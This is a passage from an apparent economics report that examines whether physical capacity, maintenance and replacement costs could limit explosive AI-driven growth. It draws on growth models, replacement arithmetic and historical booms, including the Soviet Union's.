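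The forecasts have also changed between versions. In January 2026, the gain in income by 2060 was 19% in the slower simulation instead of 13%. By May, Jones's fast case had growth of 13% in 2040, up from just under 10% in March.

### Aiming research at the bottleneck

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to this model's assumption that ideas improve machines at all tasks together. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task was holding up the rest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a model in which machines improve as they gather data. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, investment shifts towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite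 bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

Coey also doubts that relationships estimated over the past 40 years or more will still hold with AI. For example, AI may help scientists find and combine earlier ideas, which would make research more productive. Software agents are also beginning to resemble an extra supply of workers, which Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. Coey admits that suggesting these additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

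The objection about directed research is the most relevant to factories and power lines. A shortage of electricians would make a robot electrician very valuable, but we can't tell from the size of the reward whether engineers would need two years or twenty to develop one. Digital workers could help design it, but they couldn't pull cable in the meantime.

### When intelligence grows faster than physical capacity

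Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide fast work from slow work by whether a person could do the task remotely or would have to be physically present. They count surgery and classroom teaching as physical, although both require a lot of thought.

Intelligence work and physical work combine through a constant-elasticity formula, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains when physical capacity stays the same. In a car factory, for example, better controllers raise output and reduce scrap only until the machines reach their mechanical limits. In one simulation, the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, but wages level off some time after AI has replaced all the workers in the intelligence sector.

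The conclusion follows from the assumption that physical capacity does not keep up. Kording and Marinescu defend that assumption by saying that robots, limited by their bodies, improve much more slowly than software. Most of their other evidence concerns the returns to intelligence. They note, for instance, that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that cheap computing brought only moderate economic growth. These observations make it plausible that thinking alone has limited value, but they don't show how quickly an economy with capable robots could build more factories.

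If robots can make more robots, along with the mines and power stations that supply them, physical capacity can grow. In the two-task example, b can then rise above 1, and output can grow as fast as b does. Binder's growth rates are in effect estimates of how fast that growth could be. More intelligence would still add little to a given set of machines, as in Kording and Marinescu's result, but this would no longer limit long-run growth.

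Output can also keep rising with fixed physical capacity if intelligence can replace physical work, as when a video call replaces a business trip. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technology could make such replacement easier over time. This would help some services more than heavy industry, because a better design can reduce the copper in a transformer but can't eliminate it.

### Lighter machines

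*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer who builds AI systems, questions whether growth needs so much physical capacity. As people get richer, they spend more on products that are valuable for their weight, such as chips and medical equipment. A hospital scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because skilled workers make it and its specialised parts in small numbers. If skilled labour were almost free, such equipment might become much cheaper without the need for much more steel or concrete.

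This is a reasonable argument about the value of output. The engineer got the breakdown of the scanner's cost from an AI model and did not trust its exact figures, but the general point about skilled labour doesn't depend on them. The argument is less persuasive as a reply about physical growth, because an economy growing as fast as Binder's would still need a great deal of construction and machinery. An economy could become much richer by making elaborate medical equipment without being able to double its power supply every year.

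### If machines take over every bottleneck

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts with many of the same elements as Jones and Tonetti but assumes that AI can eventually do all useful work, given enough computing power. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, unless its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at its current level without holding the economy back. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, and logistics, and that supplementary work includes hospitality and the arts.

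Restrepo shows that machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks. Suppose AI ran the power stations and people did all the repairs. As computing power expanded, electricity would become plentiful and repairs would become the constraint. Each extra repair would become more valuable, until it was worth using computers and machines for repairs too, however inefficient they were at first. This would continue until no bottleneck depended on people alone. Some supplementary work could stay with people permanently, but it would not slow growth.

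Output would then grow at the same rate as computing power. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. Output growth at that rate would be just below the explosive threshold. Restrepo does not predict an infinite explosion even when AI also does scientific research.

This is a strong argument against the idea that human repair workers must hold growth back forever, but it is much less informative about the next few decades. Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do physical work, and treats computing power as a bundle of computation and energy to cover that work. The number of chips once grew quickly because the rest of the economy could easily supply what chipmakers needed. An economy that ran entirely on this bundle would also need power stations, robots and repairs to grow at the same pace.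 Restrepo takes that growth as given, which leaves open how quickly people or machines can build things.

### Doubts about the growth models

Samuel Hammond makes a different criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Many forecasts of explosive growth rely on models in which output is proportional to capital, so doubling all the machines doubles output. Hammond calls this a knife-edge assumption. If doubling the machines less than doubles output, growth eventually fades, and if it more than doubles output, growth accelerates towards infinity.

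Explosive growth could still last many years if returns diminish only slightly, but not if they diminish strongly. Suppose the stock of machines initially grows at a continuous rate of 0.69, a doubling every year, and ignore wear. If each doubling of the stock raises output by 93%, the growth rate is still 0.49 after a thousandfold expansion. If each doubling raises output by only 74%, the rate falls to 0.17, well below the explosive threshold.

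Erdil and Besiroglu argue that new ideas can make up for diminishing returns. By their calculation, growth still accelerates if a 1% increase in all reproducible inputs raises output by at least 0.68%, because extra research contributes the other 0.32%. Hammond replies that the 0.32 comes from past research and would probably shrink towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, without a major technological breakthrough. Binder's calculation avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on new ideas after full automation. But it assumes that a copy of every industry and its suppliers would be as productive as the original, which becomes less likely as good ore and suitable land run out.

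Hammond also argues that success in one industry doesn't necessarily spread to the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits and make pizza ever more cheaply, but eventually customers have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and better pizza ovens don't help make hamburgers. Production also needs buyers. Hammond expects that if owners spent all their income on more factories, they would end up with something like China's empty cities.

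These points are stronger against a forecast of measured world output than against Binder's physical forecast. Many industries use machine tools, electricity and robots, and rival states might keep producing them for military reasons even if consumers wanted little more. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively while consumer preferences slowed growth in official output figures.

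Hammond expects AI to bring a large but temporary increase in growth and struggles to imagine growth staying at 30%. Hammond thinks present institutions could not handle that speed, and that overriding them would involve large violations of property rights. This is more a political judgement than a result from growth theory, but such limits may matter just as much to a company that needs land for a power line.

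### How much room the bottlenecks leave

Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and capital the most plausible bottlenecks other than labour. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and they estimate that sunlight could support about a thousand times today's energy use. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before reaching land and energy limits. That would allow more than 17 years of explosive growth at 30% a year, but less than seven years if output doubled annually.

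Capital could limit how quickly growth accelerates. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could plausibly help the world double the higher rate. Hammond answers that China was growing from a much lower base. A person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be fatal. China was also able to buy machines and copy methods that richer countries already had, so its record is encouraging but doesn't establish how fast the whole world could grow at once.

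Erdil and Besiroglu count one major new bottleneck, slow population growth, during the roughly thirtyfold rise in growth rates since the agricultural era. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth rates rise another tenfold. One past case is weak evidence, and they lower the estimate substantially after looking at particular resources. They judge it unlikely that land, energy or capital would prevent explosive growth.

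They find slow automation of physical work one of the more convincing objections. If full automation raised output ten-thousandfold, average growth would be only 12% a year if the rise took 80 years, but 30% if it took 35. They think the transition could take about 30 to 40 years at most. If tasks substitute poorly for one another, most of the growth would also come near the end, when machines took over the last bottlenecks.

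Erdil and Besiroglu worry more about a combination of obstacles. If people must continue to do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is only one-third, automation raises output only eightfold, even when workers move freely. Growth would average less than 30% a year if that increase took more than eight years. They consider both assumptions pessimistic. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI can do nearly all tasks, and regard estimates below 20% as unreasonable.

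### Whether building and repair stay slow

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, caring for a dementia patient and running a kindergarten. An industrial boom could continue without robot kindergarten teachers, but not for long without someone to install and repair wiring. On the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. McCluskey also expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around the end of the decade, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

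The prediction rests mainly on rapid progress on cognitive tests, which McCluskey expects to carry over to physical work. McCluskey thinks that robot software is no longer the main obstacle and that ordinary hardware engineering can solve most of the remaining problems. Several more years of unreliable robot hands or expensive training would considerably delay the predicted outcome.

McCluskey also argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is correct for the growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's model, where output becomes proportional to capital once machines do everything. But in the model, any kind of output can become new capital with no construction delay or wait for equipment such as transformers, and a fixed 5% of capital wears out each year. If power stations or spare parts multiplied more slowly than robots, the elasticity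 would matter again, and McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

Capable robots would therefore remove the human bottleneck, but physical ones might remain. Robot engineers, like human ones, would have had to wait to service the North Hyde transformer until the network could run without it.

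## The case that upkeep limits growth, and how the burden changes with speed

The view that upkeep is an underrated limit comes mainly from historians of technology, who have complained for about twenty years that people celebrate inventions and ignore the work of keeping things running. They were not writing about a fully automated economy, so anyone applying their case to explosive growth has to do the arithmetic themselves.

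### What the maintenance scholars argue

The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that a technology's importance depends on how widely people use it, not on when it was invented. By that measure, old machines and the people who repair them matter far more than most histories suggest. In *Hail the maintainers*, Vinsel and Russell (2016) wrote that capitalism is good at innovation but bad at maintenance, and that maintenance matters more in most people's lives. They started a research network, The Maintainers, the same year, according to Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care*. In an interview with The Art of Manliness, *In Praise of Maintenance in a World Obsessed With Innovation*, Vinsel discussed how businesses and governments keep building new things without paying to look after the old ones.

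Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a 1960s guide to tools and skills, is writing a broader study called *Maintenance*. He uses the word for everything that keeps a thing going, including monitoring, repair and eventual replacement. Preventive work is easy to put off because the need for it builds gradually and out of sight until something breaks. Brand doubts that maintenance has any interesting general laws and relies mostly on stories.

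Many of the stories are about contests. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), Brand describes a 1968 race in which nine people set out to sail around the world alone. Only Robin Knox-Johnston finished, after 312 days of almost constant repairs. He had no solder when he needed it, so he collected tiny dots of it from spare light bulbs. Brand also thinks better maintenance helped Israel defeat Egypt in 1973, because Israeli crews repaired damaged tanks while Egyptian crews often abandoned theirs. These examples make it plausible that repair can decide a close contest, but Brand chose them knowing the outcomes, and they don't show how much repair slows growth.

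Strange Loop Canon's *Maintenance, a theory* argues that the Roman world fell apart when it could no longer maintain its aqueducts, mills and shipping routes. But in the essay's account, invasions and piracy came first, so the failure of maintenance was at least partly a result of the collapse.

These sources say little about AI. Edgerton's book and Vinsel and Russell's essay predate today's AI systems, and Brand's introduction mentions AI only as a search tool. On EconTalk, Brand expects AI to take over much of the tedious work of keeping software running, though he adds that people may then spend more of their lives arguing with robots. If he is right, maintenance would become cheaper, at least for software.

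In the same conversation, Brand says that manufacturers and airlines study maintenance closely. The host, the economist Russ Roberts, suggests that public infrastructure does worse because the people in charge of it don't bear the consequences of letting it decay. If that is right, the machine-tool factories in an industrial boom would probably be in good repair, and the roads and power lines they share would be at greater risk of neglect.

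### What maintenance costs

Few countries measure maintenance as a whole. The best figures come from a Canadian survey that asked businesses and public bodies about repairs as well as new investment. McGrattan and Schmitz (1999) used it in *Maintenance and Repair* to show that maintenance and repair came to about 6% of Canada's GDP between 1961 and 1993. Spending on equipment repairs was about half of spending on new equipment. Canada spent more than four times as much on maintenance as on research and development (R&D), yet standard growth models include R&D but not maintenance.

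BCIS's *Economic Significance of Maintenance Report* (2026) puts British spending on building maintenance at £100.6 billion in 2024, or 3.5% of GDP, the highest share in ten years. Repair and maintenance made up 37.5% of all construction output, up from 34.8% the year before. The older Canadian figure also includes machinery, so the gap between the two doesn't mean that maintenance has become cheaper.

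Better figures are hard to get because companies and governments tend to record maintenance together with operating costs. When Brand asked Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on large construction projects, about infrastructure maintenance, Flyvbjerg said he couldn't tell him anything. Brand attributes this to accounts that don't separate the two well enough to allow analysis.

### A ceiling set by repair workers

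Upkeep could limit growth most severely if people had to do the repairs. Suppose each machine needs a fixed number of hours of human repair time a year. Then

largest possible stock of machines = repair hours available ÷ repair hours per machine

If 1,000 mechanics each work 2,000 hours a year, and each machine needs 200 hours of maintenance a year, they can keep 10,000 machines running. Robot factories could build another 1,000, but those would stop working as soon as they needed maintenance. The number of mechanics therefore limits the number of working machines, and further investment adds nothing beyond that limit.

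Automating 95% of the repair time would cut human labor to 10 hours per machine and raise the ceiling twentyfold, to 200,000 machines. Automating all of it would remove the ceiling. The last 5% therefore matters much more than the first 95% in the long run, but a twentyfold increase would still allow about eleven years of growth at 30% a year.

The ceiling would also rise if automation kept improving. If engineers halved the remaining human time every year, the same mechanics could maintain twice as many machines every year, and repairs would never prevent the stock from doubling annually. At the historical pace, repairs would prevent it, because automating 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, Jones and Tonetti's figure, would raise the ceiling by less than 2% a year. More people could also retrain as mechanics.

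The weakest assumption is that every machine must be repaired. McGrattan and Schmitz found that maintenance is partly a substitute for investment, and in some periods largely so. An owner who can't find a mechanic can buy a new machine instead. If a machine lasts twenty years with repairs and five without, going without repairs raises the average yearly loss from 5% to 20% of its price. If each machine's worth of capital produces 0.8 machines a year, growth then falls from 0.75 to 0.60 a year, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 14. In this case, the shortage of mechanics slows growth but doesn't cap the number of machines.

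Replacement works well for a pump held in place by two bolts, but badly for a dam or a cable under a city street, where removing the old one is most of the job. Even the new pump has to be installed, and if only people could do that, the supply of workers would again limit growth. The argument for a hard ceiling is therefore strongest for large, fixed infrastructure, and it depends on robots being unable to do some essential part of the work.

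### Once machines do the repairs

When robots can repair machines and each other, upkeep simply uses up part of what the economy produces. Growth equals new capital produced per unit of existing capital, minus upkeep, as in Trammell and Korinek's formula. Suppose an economy can produce new capital equal to 80% of its existing stock each year. The table shows growth at different rates of upkeep, first if all output is reinvested and then if people consume half of it.

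| Upkeep a year | Growth, all reinvested | Doubling time | Growth, half consumed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 years | 0.3 | 2.3 years |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 years | 0.2 | 3.5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 0.1 | 6.9 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 years | 0 | Never |

If an economy reinvests all its output, doubling upkeep from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only about two months to the doubling time. Upkeep would have to exceed 0.54, or two-thirds of output, to bring growth below the explosive threshold. But if the economy consumes half its output, the same increase from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers growth from 35% a year to 22%, which is below the threshold.

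Upkeep is the heaviest burden for an economy that grows slowly. If new capital each year equals 8% of the existing stock and upkeep takes 5%, the stock grows 3% a year, and one extra percentage point of upkeep cuts that growth by a third. If the stock were growing 70% a year, the same extra point would cut growth by about a seventieth. People who work with today's infrastructure are right to see upkeep as a serious drain on investment, but their experience would be a poor guide to an economy that reinvested most of a much larger output.

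Repair robots need repairs too, but the total number of robots required is modest. If every ten machines need one repair robot that costs as much as a machine, and every ten robots need another robot, then 1,000 machines need 100 robots, which need 10 more, which need one more, for a total of about 1,111 machines and robots. Production per unit of capital falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and growth at an upkeep of 0.1 falls from 0.70 to 0.62. The total grows without limit only if each machine or robot needs at least one full robot to maintain it.

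### Repairs in the industrial accounts

Binder's growth rates already include the repairs that American industry carried out in 2017, though not as a single line item. If a steel mill pays an outside firm to fix a crane, the input-output table records a purchase of services, and spare parts also count as purchases. If the mill's own mechanics fix the crane, their pay is part of the mill's wage bill, which Binder's model replaces with the cost of robots and computing. Replacing the crane counts as depreciation. No entry records the hours when the crane stands idle, but they reduce what the mill produces from its equipment.

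Binder therefore does account for maintenance, but repairs might not stay as cheap when factories run day and night. In the model, each tonne of steel takes the same amount of parts and services however many hours the mill runs, so purchases of them rise with output. Depreciation doesn't, because the official rates come from the ages at which owners retire their assets. In Binder's main calculation, a machine loses the same share of its value each year whether it runs 40 hours a week or 168.

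That is reasonable for a pipeline, which rusts at about the same speed whether or not anything flows through it, but it understates the wear on equipment with moving parts. Binder tested the opposite extreme, in which all depreciation rises in proportion to output. With free labour, growth at emergency utilisation falls by about 2.5 percentage points, from 0.85 to roughly 0.83. When plants run every hour of the week, it falls by about 9 points, from 1.38 to 1.29. The doubling time lengthens by less than two weeks in both cases.

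The effect is small because depreciation is small compared with what the capital produces. In the simple model above, reductions of this size imply that 7–8% of the capital wears out each year on average at today's operating hours. Maintenance would add about 3 or 4% if Americans spend the same share of GDP on it as Canadians did. That puts total upkeep a little above 0.1, at the favourable end of the table.

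Wear could rise faster than output, for instance if machines that never cooled down failed much sooner, but it would have to rise enormously to stop rapid growth. If depreciation rises in proportion to output, it comes to about 0.17 a year when plants run all week. At three times that rate, growth would still be about 0.95 a year, and the economy would double in just under nine months, before accounting for construction lags and consumption. The calculation also overstates depreciation in one respect. It assumes no new technology, but part of measured depreciation reflects owners replacing equipment because something better has come along.

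Stoppages are a bigger problem, and the test leaves them out. Even where maintenance is a small expense, its failure can cause large losses, because a machine under repair produces nothing. Losing a tenth of working time removes a tenth of all new capital. In the example above, that would lower growth by 0.08, nearly as much as doubling upkeep from 0.1 to 0.2. A stoppage at a shared facility loses more output, because everything that depends on it also stops.

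### Why fast growth shrinks the replacement bill

The economist Evsey Domar showed in 1953 that replacement takes a smaller share of investment the faster an economy grows. Takatera, in *Economics of Depreciation Financing*, explains the reasoning. Suppose every machine lasts exactly L years and purchases of machines grow at a continuous rate g. The machines that wear out this year are the ones that owners bought L years ago, when purchases were much smaller. If owners replace all of them, then

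replacement's share of investment = e^(−gL)

Only the product of growth and lifetime matters. In Domar's table, replacement takes 91% of investment when the product is 0.1, 37% when it is 1 and 5% when it is 3. Applied to the growth rates in this debate, the formula gives:

| Lifetime | 3% growth | 30% growth | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 74% | 50% |
| 5 years | 86% | 22% | 3% |
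| 10 years | 74% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 30 years | 41% | 0.01% | Almost nothing |

When growth is explosive, replacing thirty-year assets such as buildings and power lines takes up almost none of the budget. Owners would still have to replace just as many old buildings, but these would be very few compared with the new ones being built.

American accounts show how much an asset's lifetime matters, even at ordinary growth rates. Poleg calculates in *How Much Each Capital Base Must Rebuild Every Year* that businesses invested $4.20 in 2024 for every $100 of buildings and other structures they owned. They invested $29.60 for every $100 of software, research and artistic works, and $24.40 of that only made up for depreciation. Software loses value mostly by going out of date. A heavily automated economy would also own many AI chips, and its replacement costs would depend a good deal on how long they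 last.

Domar's formula overstates how much faster growth reduces the replacement burden if machines fail at random instead of at a fixed age. Suppose a fifth of all machines fail every year, whatever their age. Replacement then takes 87% of investment at 3% growth, 40% at 30% growth and 22% when the economy doubles every year. The share still falls, but far less than the drop from 86% to 3% for machines that all last exactly five years. Real equipment lies between these two cases, and some of it is most likely to fail when new. In an economy that doubled every year, half of all machines would be less than a year old, so faulty parts and bad installation would cause more failures than old age.

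A young stock of machines also includes few old ones to take apart. EconTalk's discussion of the Ford Model T describes junkyards as warehouses of spare parts, because any old car could supply parts for another. If machines lasted five years and their number doubled every year, owners would scrap one machine for every 62 in service, so nearly all spare parts and metal would have to be new.

### Why the bill returns when growth slows

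Takatera reproduces an example that Friedrich Engels, who had worked in the cotton trade, worked out for Karl Marx in 1867. A cotton spinner buys 1,000 spindles for £1,000. Each spindle lasts ten years, so the spinner sets aside a tenth of its price every year to replace it. Until the first spindles wear out, the spinner spends this money on more spindles, and by the tenth year the mill has 2,357. The original 1,000 then wear out together, leaving 1,593 even after that year's purchases.

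The mill lost a third of its spindles in one year, although nothing unexpected had happened and the spinner had spent the replacement fund only on spindles. For a decade the machinery had been young, so the spinner could use the fund to expand. Once the machines varied in age, the same money had to be spent on maintaining the existing ones.

Something similar would happen to an economy that stopped growing after a rapid expansion. Suppose machines last five years and purchases double every year, reaching 1,024 in year ten. The economy then stops expanding, perhaps because it has run short of energy, and buys only replacements for machines that wear out.

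| Year | Machines worn out | Machines bought |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 64 | 64 |
| 12 | 128 | 128 |
| 13 | 256 | 256 |
| 14 | 512 | 512 |
| 15 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Replacements make up 3% of machine purchases in the last year of growth and all of them a year later. The number of machines to replace rises thirty-two-fold in the five years after that last year of growth. But orders to the factories that build the machines first fall by 94% in a single year. If those factories close, nobody will be able to supply the 1,024 machines needed in year 15, when more than half of the stock wears out.

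A gradual slowdown would soften the effect, as would a mix of machines with different lifetimes. Owners could also keep the factories busy by replacing some machines early. But whatever the details, fast growth postpones most replacement to a time when the economy has less new output to devote to it.

Upkeep is therefore unlikely to cause a slowdown, but it would probably make one worse. For long-lived assets, the heaviest upkeep comes due decades later, which gives owners more time to prepare for it but also more time to forget about it, as some of today's maintenance backlogs suggest.

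### Cheap buildings and disposable machines

Binder told Forethought, a research organisation, that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure, mainly because of the return builders could earn on the money they save. For example, one warehouse might cost 100 and last forty years, while another costs 50 and lasts five. At 3% growth, the 50 saved grows to 58 in five years, which pays for one new cheap warehouse but not for the six more needed to reach forty years. If the economy doubles every year, the 50 saved grows to 1,600 over the same period, while another cheap warehouse still costs 50.

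To compare the two properly, one can ask how much money an owner would have to set aside today to have a warehouse forever:

money needed = price ÷ (1 − e^(−gL))

| Growth rate | Forty-year warehouse | Five-year warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 143 | 359 |
| 14% | 100 | 99 |
| 30% | 100 | 64 |
| Doubling every year | 100 | 52 |

A durable warehouse is much cheaper than a flimsy one at today's growth rate. The two cost about the same at 14% growth, and at explosive rates the flimsy one is the better investment. Much of what looks like good engineering today would be wasteful in an economy that could double its capital long before its buildings wore out.

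The same logic applies to some maintenance. Repainting a steel bridge to save it from rust in thirty years is sensible at 3% growth, because the money would not grow much elsewhere. When the economy doubles every year, the owner would do better to let the bridge rust and build more machines. But changing the oil in a machine that would otherwise seize up next month is worthwhile at any growth rate. So a fast-growing economy would still do a lot of maintenance, but less of the kind that pays off slowly.

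Not everything can be disposable. The comparison includes only the price of the warehouse, not the damage if its roof falls on the machines inside. For a power line or a water main, the damage from a failure could easily exceed the savings, especially if nobody knew exactly when it would fail. Frequent replacement also means more interruptions and more work for installation crews.

Cheap equipment can be easy to maintain. The American M16 rifle was in some ways more advanced than the Soviet AK-47, but it jammed often in Vietnam, and at first American soldiers had no cleaning rods in the field. The AK-47 carried its rod under the barrel, and its designers expected conscripts to maintain it without a manual. Ford's Model T was also crude compared with a Rolls-Royce, but owners could fix it themselves, and Ford made more than 15 million while Rolls-Royce made nearly 8,000 cars. Strange Loop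 Canon argues that standard parts solve the maintenance problem because they let less skilled people make repairs. Standard parts would probably help robots too, and an economy that had built most of its machines in the past two years could standardise them more easily than one with equipment from every decade since the 1950s.

Disposable infrastructure would, however, make the end of a boom more dangerous. Owners of warehouses built to last forty years could spread the replacement cost over decades, while warehouses built to last five years would all need replacing within five years. A planner who knew when growth would slow could switch to durable construction shortly beforehand. Private owners would have to guess the date, and any who switched too early would fall behind competitors who were still building cheaply.

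## What past maintenance backlogs and rapid build-ups show

The arithmetic of replacement implies that fast growth postpones much of the cost of upkeep, and that this cost returns when growth slows. History offers a partial test. A few large economies have grown at about half the explosive rate for several years, and many slow-growing ones have let their roads, buildings and railways decay. If neglected upkeep can stop a boom, some of the fast-growing economies should have run into trouble while they were still expanding.

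### The fastest expansions on record

| Expansion | What grew | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940–44 | Real output | About 15% | 4.9 years |
| China, 2004–07 | Electricity production | 14.2% | 5.2 years |
| South Korea, at its peak | Capital stock | 13.2% | 5.6 years |
| Soviet Union, 1950–60 | Capital stock | 9.5% | 7.6 years |

The engineer in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives the Chinese and Korean rates without a source. The Chinese rate agrees with official statistics, in which electricity production rose from about 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2004 to 3,280 in 2007. The Korean rate is harder to check because every estimate of a country's capital stock depends on assumptions about depreciation. The Soviet rate comes from the economic historian Robert Allen.

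American output rose by more than three-quarters in the four war years, and output of some goods rose much faster. Production of military aircraft doubled every year on average, from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. The country began with idle capacity, since about one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and it gave up a lot of civilian production. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to war work. Steel, copper and aluminium ran short that year, and workers became scarce soon after. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that manufacturing became less productive during the war, partly because factories had to make unfamiliar products and kept running out of materials.

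Americans postponed replacing much of their equipment during the Second World War. The railways roughly doubled the freight they carried with few extra locomotives, and drivers kept old cars going on rationed tyres. But the government protected maintenance through the War Production Board, which allocated materials and gave factories priority for repair parts. Growth did not visibly suffer. However, four years is much less than the life of a locomotive, and after the war the country could use its enlarged industry to replace what it had worn out.

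China's electricity boom started with blackouts because demand had outgrown the supply of power stations by 2003. Coal supply and rail transport repeatedly held the industry back, but breakdowns of old plants were not a major limit. Between 2006 and 2010 the government closed about 77 gigawatts of small, inefficient power stations that still worked, while total capacity grew from roughly 520 to 960 gigawatts. Replacing the closed plants took about a seventh of the new capacity.

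South Korea relied on foreign loans and imported machinery, and its economy shrank briefly in 1980 after an oil shock, political turmoil and overbuilding in heavy industry. Some of the harm from building quickly appeared much later. The Seongsu Bridge in Seoul opened in 1979 and collapsed in October 1994, killing 32 people. Its welds were poor, and inspectors had failed to catch the damage. South Korea's economy still grew by about 9% in 1994.

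So maintenance doesn't appear to have limited the speed of the American, Chinese or Korean booms. This is moderately good evidence that an economy can double in about five years without a maintenance crisis, but weaker evidence that it can double every year without one, especially since Korea and China could import machines and parts.

### Old machines in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the strongest case that upkeep matters during a boom. Soviet planners expanded the capital stock rapidly for decades while keeping old equipment in service, and eventually new investment brought little growth. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, reports that output grew by more than 5% a year up to 1970 but by only 2% a year in 1980–85, when capital was still growing by 6.3% a year.

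The early years resemble Binder's plan for a fast-growing economy. In the 1930s, planners raised the share of machinery and construction used to produce more of both from 7% to 23%. In Allen's simulation, this change alone speeds up growth and raises the capital stock outside farming by 71% by 1939.

Popov (2006), in *Life cycle of the centrally planned economy*, blames the later slowdown on the failure to replace those machines as they aged. Planners judged factories by whether they met output targets. Replacing an old machine stopped production for a while, whereas building a new plant added to existing output. Managers therefore kept repairing old equipment until it fell apart. Across 16 kinds of industrial capacity, rebuilding existing plants supplied an average of only 23% of the capacity brought into use between 1971 and 1989.

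Soviet industrial equipment typically lasted 24 to 28 years, although official depreciation rules assumed 13. Its average age rose from 8.3 years in 1970 to 10.3 in 1989, and the share over 20 years old rose from 8% to 14%. Factories retired 2–3% of their capital a year in the 1980s, compared with 4–5% in American manufacturing. "Capital repair", the Soviet term for major overhauls, cost more than a third as much as annual investment.

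Some of these figures are what one would expect of a growing economy. Popov finds that replacement took less than 20% of Soviet industrial investment for most of the 1960s to the 1980s, compared with 50–60% in American manufacturing. Domar's formula implies that replacing equipment that lasts 25 years should take about 15% of investment when capital grows at 8% a year, and about 22% when it grows at 6.3%. The low Soviet share therefore doesn't by itself prove neglect. It would have been well over a third if factories had scrapped their machines after the official 13 years, so whether there was neglect depends on whether they were wrong to keep them longer.

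Ageing is ambiguous too, because a stock of machines gets older when its growth slows. If every machine lasts 24 years, a slowdown in annual growth from 8% to 6.3% eventually raises the average age from about 8.5 years to 9.2. That would account for nearly half the rise in the Soviet average up to 1985. Soviet repair costs were not obviously extreme either. Canadians spent about half as much on repairing equipment as on buying it, though the Soviet figure leaves out routine repairs.

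Soviet farms provide better evidence of a real repair problem. *Why the Soviet Union under Khrushchev and Brezhnev failed*, a history of farm mechanisation, describes badly made machinery that needed too many repairs and spare parts, and drivers and mechanics who rarely stayed long in a job. Officials listed essentially the same faults in 1955, in the late 1960s and in 1986. Parts and skilled workers were scarce, but thirty years was long enough to make the parts and train the workers. Badly made machines also keep needing repairs, however many mechanics there are.

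### Why Soviet returns fell

*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) points to a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to explain why Soviet growth slowed. Extra machines were a poor substitute for extra workers, so returns to capital fell especially fast once the supply of underemployed farm workers ran out. In Japan and South Korea, capital also grew faster than output, but with much less damage to growth.

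Their calculations, which Popov reproduces, show how much depends on the elasticity. All figures are growth rates in percent a year.

| Period | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Productivity, if elasticity is 1 | Productivity, if elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

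If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was one, Soviet productivity growth collapsed, but if it was 0.4, productivity growth hardly changed and output growth slowed because the country added machines without enough workers to run them. Allen reports that the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. In machine-building, Popov counts only 63 workers for every 100 machines. The Soviet Union had about two and a half times as many of these machines as the United States and ran each for half as many hours.

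The statistical evidence for a low elasticity is less secure than it once seemed. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's original study and showed that correcting it changed the results substantially. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepted the criticism but said a modified version of their model still gave a low elasticity. *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth* (Bairam, 1990) used a different method and also found an elasticity that was below one and falling quickly.

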